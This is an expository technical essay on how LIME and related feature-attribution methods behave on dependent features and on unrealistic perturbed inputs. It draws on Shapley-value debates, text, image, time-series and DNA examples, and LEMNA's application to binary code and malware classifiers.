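The first two classifiers each use a different keyword. No test on files from the collection could distinguish them, yet LIME gives them opposite explanations because it also queries them on files that contain only one of the keywords. On those files, one classifier returns 0.9 and the other 0.1. The linear fit is exact for both classifiers, so changing the sample weights would not change the coefficients. Both explanations are correct as descriptions of the two programs.

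The last two classifiers, used earlier as an example of a hidden interaction, differ only on files with a single keyword, but LIME gives both the same coefficients because its surrogate has no term for the product. So a user would see a difference between the first two classifiers that never appears on real files, but miss the same kind of difference between the last two.

Something similar may have happened in the heart attack data. Salih and colleagues trained four types of classifier with comparable accuracy and ran LIME on the same person for each. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in logistic regression and a support vector machine, and against one in a decision tree and a boosted set of trees. Their warning that LIME is "model-dependent" applies to readers who take its output as a finding about alcohol and heart attacks. An explanation of a classifier ought to change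 when the classifier does, and these four were not interchangeable even on a real record, since they gave this person different probabilities.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have debated whether to treat features as independent mainly in connection with Shapley values, another way to attribute a prediction to features. Shapley values are calculated by revealing an input's features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected score, and averaging over all possible orders. Because the classifier needs a value for every feature, the calculation requires a decision about how to fill in those still hidden.

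The observational version fills in values that accompany the revealed features in real data. The interventional version draws values from their overall distribution, regardless of which features have been revealed. If half of all files have the two keywords, the classifier that uses only "stream" gives an average score of 0.5. It gives a file with both keywords 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.4 to divide up.

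In the observational version, revealing "endstream" first implies that "stream" is present, so the expected score rises to 0.9 and "stream" adds nothing afterwards. In the other order, "stream" gets the whole 0.4. Averaged over both orders, each keyword gets 0.2. In the interventional version, revealing "endstream" never changes the expected score, so "stream" gets 0.4 and "endstream" gets 0. The classifier that uses only "endstream" has the same observational explanation as this one, but its interventional explanation swaps the two values.

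Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this form to argue on causal grounds for the interventional version. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, and one can change any of them alone, regardless of the causal relations among the real properties. A feature that the algorithm ignores therefore has no influence and should get an attribution of zero. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, had been justified with the observational version but used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was correct, and wrote partly to stop others from "improving" it.

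Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model, while observational values are true to the data.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict which applicants would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one of the two kinds of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That ranking is therefore more useful to a rejected applicant, who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. However, this result was almost certain, because setting one feature to its average in a linear model changes the log odds by exactly that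 feature's interventional value.

The second example uses gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments cares about the disease, not about which of two near-identical genes the Lasso kept. Here too there was an alternative, which was to use a penalty that spreads the coefficients over correlated genes. The model then captures the correlations better, and interventional values reflect them.

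Chen and colleagues also show that observational values can give credit to a feature the model never received. Their model predicted deaths within five years among participants in a US health survey, using four features that did not include body mass index. Body mass index still got credit because it is correlated with those four. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model reconstructs a forbidden characteristic, such as race, from permitted ones, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model computes. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI.

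*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes the case against breaking up dependent features by studying methods that shuffle one column of the data and measure how much worse a model's predictions become. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model must then extrapolate, that is, predict for cases unlike any in its training data.

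Hooker and Mentch tested the effect of extrapolation by simulating outcomes from a known linear formula with ten features and training random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time. Five features had the same coefficient. When all features were independent, these five ranked as equally important in every type of model. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, that pair ranked above the other three in the forests and neural networks, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. The ranking stayed correct in the linear models. The distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination they call very common.

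They explain the cause with a simpler example, in which the outcome depends on one feature and a second, highly correlated feature has no effect. A random forest learns this well where there is data. But there is almost no data where one feature is high and the other is low, so each tree predicts an average from one of the regions with data. The forest's predictions there depend on both features, so shuffling the irrelevant feature changes the predictions and makes that feature appear important.

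These importance scores are for whole datasets, but LIME's queries raise the same difficulty, since a classifier can behave differently on them than on real data. A defender of the interventional view could answer that the forest does respond to the second feature in that region, so a method that reports this is true to the model. That seems right, but it also means that an explanation can be true to the model and still mostly describe behaviour that no real input will produce.

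In this dispute LIME is closer to the model side, because features the classifier ignores get a coefficient of zero. But it breaks more dependence than Janzing and colleagues ask for. They draw the hidden features independently of the revealed ones but jointly with each other, so a hidden "stream" and a hidden "endstream" still match. LIME's samples break up such pairs too. So someone can want an explanation that is true to the model and still object to LIME's samples.

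For a malware detector, both questions are reasonable. Someone studying how an attacker could evade the detector needs to know which of the two keywords it uses, because attackers don't have to write files that resemble the training data. Someone studying what malicious files have in common should see both keywords. The distinction remains in use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes both kinds of Shapley value as useful, and *Null importance* (2026) separates a feature's causal influence from its statistical association with the outcome and from its usefulness for prediction.

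Amoukou and Brunel propose a rule that allows for both views. A feature should get no credit if the model doesn't use it and it is statistically independent of every feature the model does use. They show that LIME has trouble finding the right features even when all features are independent. Their test classifier uses features 1 and 2 if feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 if it is positive. For an input where feature 6 is clearly negative, small changes to features 3 and 4 have no effect. But LIME's samples include many where feature 6 is positive, and in those samples features 3 and 4 do affect the score. If feature 6 is positive in half the samples and all samples have equal weight, features 3 and 4 get half the coefficients they would have in a classifier that always used them. The error comes from feature interaction and a wide neighbourhood, so better sampling of dependent features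 would not fix it.

### Why images are thought to suffer less

Critics who write about security software tend to assume that LIME does best on images, even though the strong dependence between neighbouring pixels might suggest that it would do worst on them.

In images, LIME removes whole patches of similar pixels, so the most strongly dependent pixels are kept or removed together. Program code has no equally obvious grouping. Guo and colleagues similarly note that convolutional networks, the usual classifiers for images, benefit from the way features group together in two dimensions, while the inputs of their security applications have no such structure.

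The other reason is that viewers tolerate imprecision in images. Guo and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "orange", with the most influential pixels highlighted. The highlighting is inaccurate around the edges, but anyone can see that it covers the fruit. In binary code, they write, highlighting one wrong byte may lead an analyst to a serious misinterpretation. This is a good reason to demand more accurate explanations for code, but it doesn't show that LIME is more accurate on images. Highlighting the wrong pixels is an error just as highlighting the wrong byte is, but viewers can correct for it because they know what an orange looks like.

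Patches still depend on one another, as the photograph of the dog showed. LIME's coin flips also make the altered images quite unlike photographs. The example image in *What does LIME really see in images?* has 72 patches. With that many, about 95% of the altered copies lose between 28 and 44 of them, so almost none are close to the original.

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so LIME cannot delete a patch and has to fill it instead. By default it uses the patch's average colour. *GLIME* (2023) lists a black fill and a blurred copy of the patch as other common choices.

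Sokol and Flach tested how the fill colour affects the results. They covered everything in their photograph except the most important patch. With average colours, the classifier still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. With black, it gave 9%, and ranked "Siberian husky" (59%) and "chihuahua" (17%) higher. They then ran LIME twice with the same random choice of patches, so that only the fill differed. The coefficients of the two leading patches were 0.41 and 0.33 with average colours, and 0.30 and 0.33 with black, which reversed their order.

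Filling patches with their average colours leaves the outlines between differently coloured patches visible and hardly changes a patch that was already uniform. Snow filled this way becomes an off-white area that still looks like snow, so Sokol and Flach doubt Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion that the snow behind this dog was important to a classifier. Black hides the content more thoroughly but adds hard edges and a colour that the classifier may associate with certain classes.

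*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls LIME's greyed-out images unrealistic and uses a neural network to fill the removed regions with plausible content instead. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) applies the same idea with a newer network. In the terms of the Shapley debate, this moves LIME towards being true to the data, because the fill depends on what is still visible. It would also bring that side's drawback. If the network can repaint a dog's missing ear from the rest of the dog, removing the ear changes little, and LIME would give it a small coefficient even if the classifier relies on it.

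Sokol and Flach consider text less prone to this problem. They argue that removing words doesn't bias the explanation, because a program can delete a word outright and many text classifiers accept input of any length. Deletion avoids the choice of a colour, but the classifier still has to score the remaining words, which may no longer form a sentence.

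## What deleting pieces does to text and other sequences

The sentence "the actors are good but the plot is not good" has ten words but only eight distinct ones, because "the" and "good" each occur twice. LIME's text version deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it has eight pieces to delete. The table shows some of the copies LIME can send to the classifier, with their default weights.

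| Words deleted | Text the classifier receives | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | the actors are good but the plot is not good | 1 |
| not | the actors are good but the plot is good | 0.97 |
| good | the actors are but the plot is not | 0.97 |
| plot | the actors are good but the is not good | 0.97 |
| the, but, plot, is | actors are good not good | 0.50 |
| good, but, the, plot, is | actors are not | 0.30 |
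| are, good, but, the, plot | actors is not | 0.30 |

Deleting "not" leaves a normal sentence that now praises the plot. In "actors are not", the negation applies to the actors instead of the plot, and "actors is not" gives a plural subject a singular verb. LIME keeps the remaining words in order but closes the gaps, so words that were far apart become neighbours. A classifier that uses pairs of adjacent words will receive "good not" from one of these copies, although the original doesn't contain that pair.

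Fewer than a quarter of the copies that keep "not" also keep "plot", "is" and "good", and those copies have about 31% of the weight. LIME therefore estimates the effect of "not" mostly from fragments in which it negates something else or nothing.

### Repeated words and word order

The two occurrences of "good" in this sentence have opposite effects. Suppose deleting the first would lower a classifier's positive score by 0.3, and deleting the second would raise it by 0.2. LIME only deletes them together, so it reports a coefficient of about +0.1, and "good" looks like a minor word. The package's option for treating each position separately would recover +0.3 and −0.2 if the two effects add up.

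Even with separate positions, a list of coefficients can't show that word order matters. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) built a test in which order decides the answer. They inserted two invented tokens (words or parts of words that a classifier treats as single units), "#0" and "#1", into ordinary reviews and comments. The label was 0 if "#0" came first and 1 if "#1" came first, and neither token predicted the label alone. The classifiers learned the rule, with at least 99.7% accuracy on texts that contained a planted pattern, while classifiers that had never seen the patterns scored 50%.

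The correct explanation is therefore known, which is rare for a neural network. Deleting either token destroys the pattern, so LIME should give both high coefficients for the predicted class. But it should do so whichever token comes first, so the user would learn that the two tokens matter but not that their order does.

The test also deals with one source of off-distribution inputs. Bastings and colleagues inserted single tokens from the pair into some of the original training texts without changing the labels, so the classifier had seen texts with only one of the two tokens during training. They tried LIME with three ways of removing a token: deleting it, replacing it with a token for unknown words, and replacing it with a mask token. Across the explanation methods they studied, such configuration details could significantly affect the results.

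### Scores that reflect the damage

Deleting a word can change a score because the classifier relied on that word, or because the deletion made the text strange. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) report that their sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a positive score of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, which normally only fills unused space in the input, the score fell to 0.890. Although the comma expresses no opinion, replacing it lowered the odds of a positive review from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

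To reduce the damage, Kim and colleagues filled the empty position with tokens generated by BERT, a language model trained to predict masked words. They averaged the classifier's scores over these tokens, weighting each score by the probability BERT assigned to the token. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral received an average importance of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding tokens.

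This suggests that padding exaggerates the importance of neutral words. But the tags record what people think of a word, and a classifier may well use a word that people consider neutral. The new scores also depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the importance of "film" in one explanation fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier did not change.

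Kim and colleagues expect networks to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which would make deleted words look too important. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues found that networks can also stay confident when almost all the words are gone. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important and stopped before the prediction changed. One reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph of text. It gave the same answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

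The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words in both the reading task and a task with questions about images. In a third task, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words. Feng and colleagues gave people 200 shortened examples from each task. Human accuracy fell from 80.6% to 31.7% in the reading task (on a score that gives credit for partly correct answers) and from 76.1% to 40.6% on the image questions. The models' predictions did not change, because the examples were shortened in a way that preserved them.

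These cases are extreme because the procedure searches for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged, whereas LIME deletes at random. The models also predate BERT. But the cases show that a classifier's confidence in a fragment may have little to do with the information in it. For example, one question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage named two teams, so the question could not be answered without the word "Broncos", but deleting it barely changed the model's confidence.

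Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, not the explanation method. A method that deletes one word would correctly show that the model hardly used "Broncos". They consider the problem more serious when the odd behaviour appears only after several deletions. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after they had removed another word that had seemed unimportant.

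### Is a strange score still the classifier's score?

A defender of interventional Shapley values would reply that the comma did affect this classifier's score, whatever the reason. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal accept this point but still object to using such scores. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, but its scores on unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

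Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both score "good" at 0.9, but one happens to score the mask at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. The importance of "good" is then 0.4 in one run and 0.1 in the other, although the two classifiers learned the same thing about the word.

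The size of the problem depends on how one removes the words. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a variant called RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared how much accuracy remained with each removal method. Using a mask token, or making the network ignore the removed positions, preserved the most accuracy. Deleting tokens outright, as LIME does by default, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more.

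Filling the gaps with a language model, as Kim and colleagues propose, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. If most of a review is missing, a language model can easily write the opposite opinion into the gaps, so accuracy can fall even if the filled-in texts are no stranger than those from other methods.

### Classifiers trained on masked text

Many text classifiers start from models such as BERT, whose initial training uses text with masked words, but that training may not prepare them for LIME's samples. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that it usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and that a model probably loses its ability to handle masks when people adapt it to a particular task. LIME removes more than 15% of the distinct words from 85% of its copies of a long text, and those copies carry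 about 70% of the weight at the default bandwidth.

Madsen and colleagues therefore add masking to the later training. They leave half of the examples in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in each of the others, between 0% and 100%. LIME chooses how many words to delete in the same way, so its copies should resemble these training examples, provided that LIME masks words instead of deleting them. Madsen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found that explanation methods that mask tokens became consistently more faithful. They counted an explanation as faithful if masking its top tokens reduced the classifier's performance more than masking random ones.

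Hase and colleagues trained BERT in a similar way, adding a copy of each training text that kept only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing tokens then hardly mattered.

They also compared LIME with a random search, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the set that best preserves the classifier's confidence in its prediction. LIME keeps the tokens with the largest coefficients. Each method could make about 1,000 queries per text. The table gives the average loss of confidence, in percentage points, when the classifier sees only the chosen 5% to 50% of the tokens. A negative number means confidence rose.

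| Dataset | LIME, ordinary BERT | Random search, ordinary BERT | LIME, BERT trained on masked text | Random search, BERT trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | 27.1 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | −14.9 | −12.7 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | −5.9 | −6.0 |

SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for the inference task that Feng and colleagues used. On SNLI, the ordinary BERT was slightly more confident on the fragments that random search found than on the full text, so the overconfidence of older models persists in transformers, the type of network BERT is. After BERT was trained on masked text, the same search could no longer find such fragments, and the model was 15.4 points less confident on the fragments than on the full text.

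LIME did worse than random search in nine of the ten comparisons. The comparison favours random search, which directly optimises what the table measures. But LIME's disadvantage shrank or disappeared on four of the five datasets when the classifier had been trained on inputs with missing tokens, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused part of the gap. On SNLI the gap was still about 12 points. Interaction between tokens is a likely reason, since the tokens with the largest separate coefficients need not be the best set to keep together. LIME did much better on almost every measure than integrated gradients, which uses the network's derivatives.

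Training on masked text also changes what an explanation means. The classifier learns to predict the label of the whole text from the words that remain. If "waste" and "time" usually occur together in bad reviews, it will learn to treat "time" as a hint that "waste" is behind the mask. Deleting "waste" then lowers the score less. In terms of the Shapley value debate, this makes explanations more true to the data and less sensitive to which of two dependent words the classifier would use in a complete text. Training on masked text also doesn't help an auditor, who has to explain a classifier that someone else has already trained.

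LIME scored very poorly in one test on ordinary BERT classifiers, but the reasons are hard to determine. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose a version that fills gaps with a language model, and compare it with standard LIME on 150 sentences. They measure how often each method ranks words that human annotators marked as important above the other words. Guessing would score 0.5. Their published figures imply that standard LIME scored about 0.51 on film reviews and about 0.25 on sentences with grammatical errors.

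Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, not fidelity. A score of 0.25 is too low to be noise, since random coefficients would give 0.5 and reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.75. The settings may be part of the cause. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, but the text version's default is 25. If they ran the text version with 0.75, a 20-word sentence missing one word would get a weight of only 0.003, leaving the regression with almost no usable data.

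### A theorem about attention

The most favourable theoretical result for LIME on networks of this kind comes from Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. They analyse a small classifier built on attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine words. The classifier gives each word a list of numbers, called its value, and a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. It multiplies each value by its share, adds the results and turns the sum into a score with a final linear step. Several parallel units, called heads, each do this, and the classifier averages their scores.

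In this analysis, LIME replaces a removed word with a token for unknown words, so the other words stay in their positions. The theorem states that a word's LIME coefficient is approximately

3/2 · (contribution of the word − contribution of the unknown-word token in its place)

averaged over the heads. A contribution is the share of attention times the value, after the final linear step. If a word has 2% of the attention and its value translates to −3, it contributes −0.06. If the unknown-word token would contribute +0.01 there, the difference is −0.07.

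This is a better explanation than the attention shares alone, which some researchers use. Shares are never negative, so they can't distinguish praise from criticism, and a word can have a large share even if the final step multiplies its value by zero. LIME correctly gives such a word a coefficient of zero when the replacement also contributes nothing. The formula also shows that the choice of replacement matters, because any word that contributes exactly as much as the unknown-word token gets a coefficient of zero.

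The theorem assumes a large bandwidth and a text that has no repeated words and fills only a vanishing fraction of the classifier's input window. Under these assumptions, the factor of 3/2 appears to be a mistake. The proof treats all numbers of deletions as equally likely among the copies that keep a given word, but those copies have usually lost fewer words than average. With the correct proportions the factor is 1, which agrees with Mardaoui and Garreau's large-bandwidth formula for a classifier that adds up its words. Both factors rank the words in the explanation in the same order. Lopardo and colleagues report a very good match between their formula and real LIME runs, for example on a review of 99 tokens. That review filled more than a third of the 256-token window, so the limiting value of the factor need not apply to it.

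The theorem's assumptions matter more for the question of dependence. In this classifier, a word's value depends only on the word and its position, so "not" can take some attention away from "good" but can't reverse its meaning. Even this effect disappears when the text fills only a tiny part of the window. The theorem therefore covers a classifier with almost no interaction between words, where a linear surrogate should work well.

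Transformers with several layers can combine "not" and "good" in an early layer and use the result later. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to these networks. They trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME's coefficients with the attention shares in its first layer. For the one review they show, the correlation was 0.67, ignoring the signs. This is weak evidence about LIME's fidelity, since their own analysis gives reasons not to treat attention as the correct answer.

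### Time series

The same difficulties arise with time series such as hourly temperatures, where neighbouring readings are usually similar. LIME usually has to replace readings instead of deleting them, as with image patches.

Suppose a sensor records 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees, and a classifier raises an alarm if two consecutive readings differ by more than 5 degrees. The original series causes no alarm. The table shows what happens if LIME replaces the third and fourth readings together.

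| Replacement | Series the classifier receives | Largest jump | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 18, 19, 0, 0, 22, 23 | 22 | yes |
| average of the series | 18, 19, 20.5, 20.5, 22, 23 | 1.5 | no |
| straight line between the neighbours | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 1 | no |

If LIME replaced the two readings with zeros, its explanation would wrongly show that they had been preventing an alarm, when the classifier is only reacting to the jumps that the zeros create. Replacing the readings with a straight line avoids the jumps, but the readings are so strongly dependent that the line restores exactly the values LIME was supposed to remove. LIME would then give the readings no weight, even if the classifier relied on them.

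LIME can also split the credit for a prediction among similar neighbours, leaving little for each. Suppose another classifier raises an alarm if any reading exceeds 30 degrees, and a hot spell produces five such readings in a row. LIME keeps each reading or replaces it with a normal one, with equal probability. A single hot reading makes a difference only if LIME has replaced the other four, which happens in one copy out of 16. If all copies are weighted equally, each hot reading therefore gets a coefficient of 1/16, or about 0.06, although the hot spell is the only reason for the alarm. If the sensor recorded twice as often and produced ten hot readings, each would get 1/512.

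Treating whole stretches of the series as single features solves this if the hot spell falls within one stretch, which then gets a coefficient of 1. If a boundary cuts through the hot spell, the two stretches get 0.5 each, so the explanation depends on how the series was divided before LIME ran.

### DNA

A DNA sequence is a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a single letter means little without its neighbours. LIME's default settings are unusable on such a string. The sequence has no spaces, so LIME would treat all of it as one word. If the user splits it into letters, there are only four distinct "words", and LIME would delete every A at once.

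Deleting individual letters by position causes a different problem, because many DNA classifiers read the string in fixed groups. A classifier that uses groups of six reads ACGTACGGTTCA as ACGTAC and GGTTCA. If LIME deletes the first C, the first group becomes AGTACG and the second becomes GTTCA plus the next letter in the sequence. The deletion changes the group that contained the C and every group after it, whereas masking a whole group leaves the others intact.

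Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, tried LIME on a transformer of this kind. The model reads 1,500 letters of DNA as 250 groups of six and predicts the source organism at three levels, from broad categories such as bacteria and viruses down to the genus. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence and level, so explaining one level for all 103,638 test sequences would take about 31 days without parallel computing. Berman and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce explanations. Training took under 16 hours, and the network then processed the whole test set in 20 minutes.

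They show LIME's explanation for one sequence, in which the groups it marks as important are scattered along the string, and call it hard to interpret. They did not measure whether those groups matter to the classifier. The scattered pattern might be correct, since transformers can combine distant parts of a sequence. The second network highlights longer continuous stretches, partly because its training penalised differences between neighbouring groups.

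Berman and colleagues' tests of the second network are more informative about deletion. That network gives each group a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier's internal representation of the group shrinks in proportion. With these partial masks, the classifier identified the phylum, the middle level, with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 97.4% on the full sequences. When they rounded the numbers, which removed the roughly one third of groups the network had rated least important and left the rest intact, accuracy fell to 52.6%.

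Some of that fall must come from lost information, because a group at 0.3 still carried some information for the classifier and a group at 0 carried none. But LIME either keeps a group or removes it completely, and on average it removes half of the groups at random. Its linear model therefore fits scores from a classifier that has probably lost most of its accuracy.

Berman and colleagues also found that some classifiers, including this one at first, are biased towards certain classes even when the whole sequence is masked. They had to apply the mask a second time, inside the network, to correct this. LIME cannot make that correction because it works from outside the network.

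## LEMNA and the case against LIME on binary code and malware

A compiled program is a long string of bytes with no markers for where one function (a self-contained block of instructions) ends and the next begins. Analysts who take apart suspected malware have to find those points early. Guo and colleagues based most of their case against LIME on this task. In one example, a neural network reads the hexadecimal bytes 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c and gives the byte 83 a probability of 0.99 of starting a function. The byte 90 is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers (the programs that produce machine code) often insert several of them before a function to align it. The byte 83 also occurs in the middle of functions, so a classifier cannot recognise a start from that byte alone.

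The network is recurrent and reads the sequence in both directions. Guo and colleagues argue that the output of such a network depends on which bytes occur together, and that a linear regression cannot approximate this because it treats each byte separately. They also object that LIME assumes the decision boundary, which separates the classifier's classes, is straight near the input. In a complex network, the boundary may be straight only in a tiny region. Many perturbed samples then land outside that region and give the fitted line the wrong slope.

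The objections about co-occurrence and curved boundaries overlap. A classifier that responds to bytes in combination has an interaction, which is one form of non-linearity. A surrogate flexible enough to follow a curved boundary would therefore also capture part of what Guo and colleagues call feature dependency.

They demand more accuracy on code than on images because one wrongly marked byte can mislead an analyst. That reason is plausible, but they did not test it on analysts. Few researchers in the field run such tests. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, found user studies in only 14% of the work it reviewed, with a median of 8 participants.

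### How LEMNA builds an explanation

LEMNA stands for Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation. Like LIME, it needs only the classifier's outputs. It explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Nullify random subsets of the input's features to create N perturbed samples, and get the classifier's score for each.
2. Fit K linear models to these samples, with a limit on how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ.
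3. Choose the linear model that best approximates the classifier near the input.
4. Rank the features by that model's coefficients and show the top few.

Guo and colleagues took the sampling from LIME. Their second step is new and combines a mixture regression with a constraint called fused lasso.

A mixture regression describes the data with several linear models instead of one:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

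Here x is a perturbed sample, y is its score, and βₖ is the list of coefficients of linear model k. A fraction πₖ of the samples belongs to model k, and εₖ is a random error with variance σₖ².

The review "not good", whose four scores LIME's surrogate could not match, shows what a second line adds. The classifier gave 0.1 to "not good", 0.3 to "not", 0.9 to "good" and 0.5 to the empty text. The line 0.3 − 0.2 · good fits both copies that contain "not", and the line 0.5 + 0.4 · good fits both copies that lack it. These lines have intercepts, which the printed formula omits. The submitted text lies on the first line, whose coefficient of −0.2 is the actual effect of "good" when "not" is present. LIME's single line gave "good" a coefficient of +0.1.

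The example also shows that if a mixture sorts its samples by an important feature, that feature can drop out of the explanation. Every copy on the chosen line contains "not", so the line gives no information about the effect of deleting it. Yet deleting "not" would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9, the largest change that any single deletion can cause here.

Nothing indicates in advance which samples belong to which line. LEMNA therefore uses expectation maximisation, a standard procedure that starts from a guess at the lines and then alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates how much of sample i belongs to line k:

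rᵢₖ = πₖ · N(yᵢ | βₖ · xᵢ, σₖ²) / Σₗ πₗ · N(yᵢ | βₗ · xᵢ, σₗ²)

N(y | m, σ²) is the height at y of a normal curve with mean m and variance σ². The full text "not good" has a score of 0.1, and one line predicts 0.1 for it while the other predicts 0.9. If the lines have equal shares and both have a standard deviation of 0.2, more than 99.9% of this sample goes to the line that predicts 0.1. The maximisation step then refits each line to its samples, sets πₖ to the line's new share of the samples and sets σₖ² to the line's average squared error. LEMNA repeats both steps until the lines hardly change.

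### What fused lasso does to neighbouring features

Fused lasso enters when LEMNA refits a line. The coefficients must minimise the line's error subject to a limit S:

|βₖ₂ − βₖ₁| + |βₖ₃ − βₖ₂| + … + |βₖ,M − βₖ,M₋₁| ≤ S

where M is the number of features. The left side adds up the jumps between neighbouring coefficients. For four bytes with coefficients 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the sum is 0.8. If a single byte has the whole effect, as in 0, 0.8, 0 and 0, the sum is 1.6. A limit of 0.8 allows only the even spread, so a small S pushes the surrogate towards blocks of equal coefficients. Guo and colleagues hope that an explanation of a bad review will then highlight the phrase "not worth the price" and not just the word "not".

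Highlighting a phrase is different from representing how its words work together. The surrogate that Guo and colleagues expect from fused lasso has the form

β₁x₁ + β₂(x₂ + x₃) + β₃(x₄ + x₅) + …

which adds x₂ and x₃ but has no term for their product. If "not" and "good" have to share one coefficient in the four-row example, least squares gives each of them −0.2, and R² falls from 0.74 to 0.23. Fused lasso therefore makes the fit worse here.

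Fused lasso doesn't model statistical dependence either. It uses the positions of bytes, but no information about which bytes occur together in real programs. It adds an assumption that neighbouring features matter about equally, which is not always true of code. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the bytes 8b 44 24 04 fetch a function's first argument, and LEMNA ranks 04 as the most important byte. They explain that the instruction would not necessarily indicate a function start if that byte had a different value.

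For binary code, Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001. S limits the total size of the 199 jumps between neighbouring coefficients in a 200-byte sequence, so no two coefficients of a line can differ by more than 0.0001. Suppose the surrogate records each byte as 1 if kept and 0 if nullified, as LIME would. If two copies have lost the same number of bytes, a line's outputs for them could then differ by at most 0.01, whichever bytes were lost. Taken literally, the formula reduces each line almost to a count of the remaining bytes, and the ranking depends on differences in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

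Results from a second implementation fit this calculation. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, with S set to 0.001 for sequences. For one malicious Android app, it rated 2,048 instructions above 0.2 on a relevance scale from −1 to 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score backwards through the network, rated only 14 that highly. Knowing that the 2,048 instructions form blocks would be little help to an analyst who has to check them by hand. LEMNA also rated many tokens as highly relevant on a network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, which Warnecke and colleagues attribute to fused lasso.

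### The experiments

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on classifiers that detect function starts in binary code and malicious PDF files. For the first task, they compiled 2,200 binaries at four optimisation levels, from O0, which translates the source code most directly, to O3, which rearranges it most. They trained one recurrent network per level on sequences of up to 200 bytes. For the second, they trained a feedforward network on 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign PDF files. Each file had 135 features, and they set every non-zero value to 1. All five classifiers were at least 98.6% accurate.

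Both LEMNA and LIME used 500 perturbed samples per explanation, and LEMNA fitted six linear models. Guo and colleagues chose equal numbers of samples to make the comparison fair, but 500 is a tenth of LIME's default.

Their first test measures how far the surrogate's output is from the classifier's score for the explained input. The table gives the root mean square error over the test data.

| | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | PDF files |
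|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.118 |
| LEMNA | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.026 |

LIME's error is about 8 to 17 times as large as LEMNA's on binary code and 4.5 times as large on PDFs. But this error is a weak measure of explanation quality, because it compares the surrogate's output with the classifier's only at the explained input. A surrogate whose coefficients were all zero and which returned 0.9 for every file would have zero error on a file that the classifier scores at 0.9.

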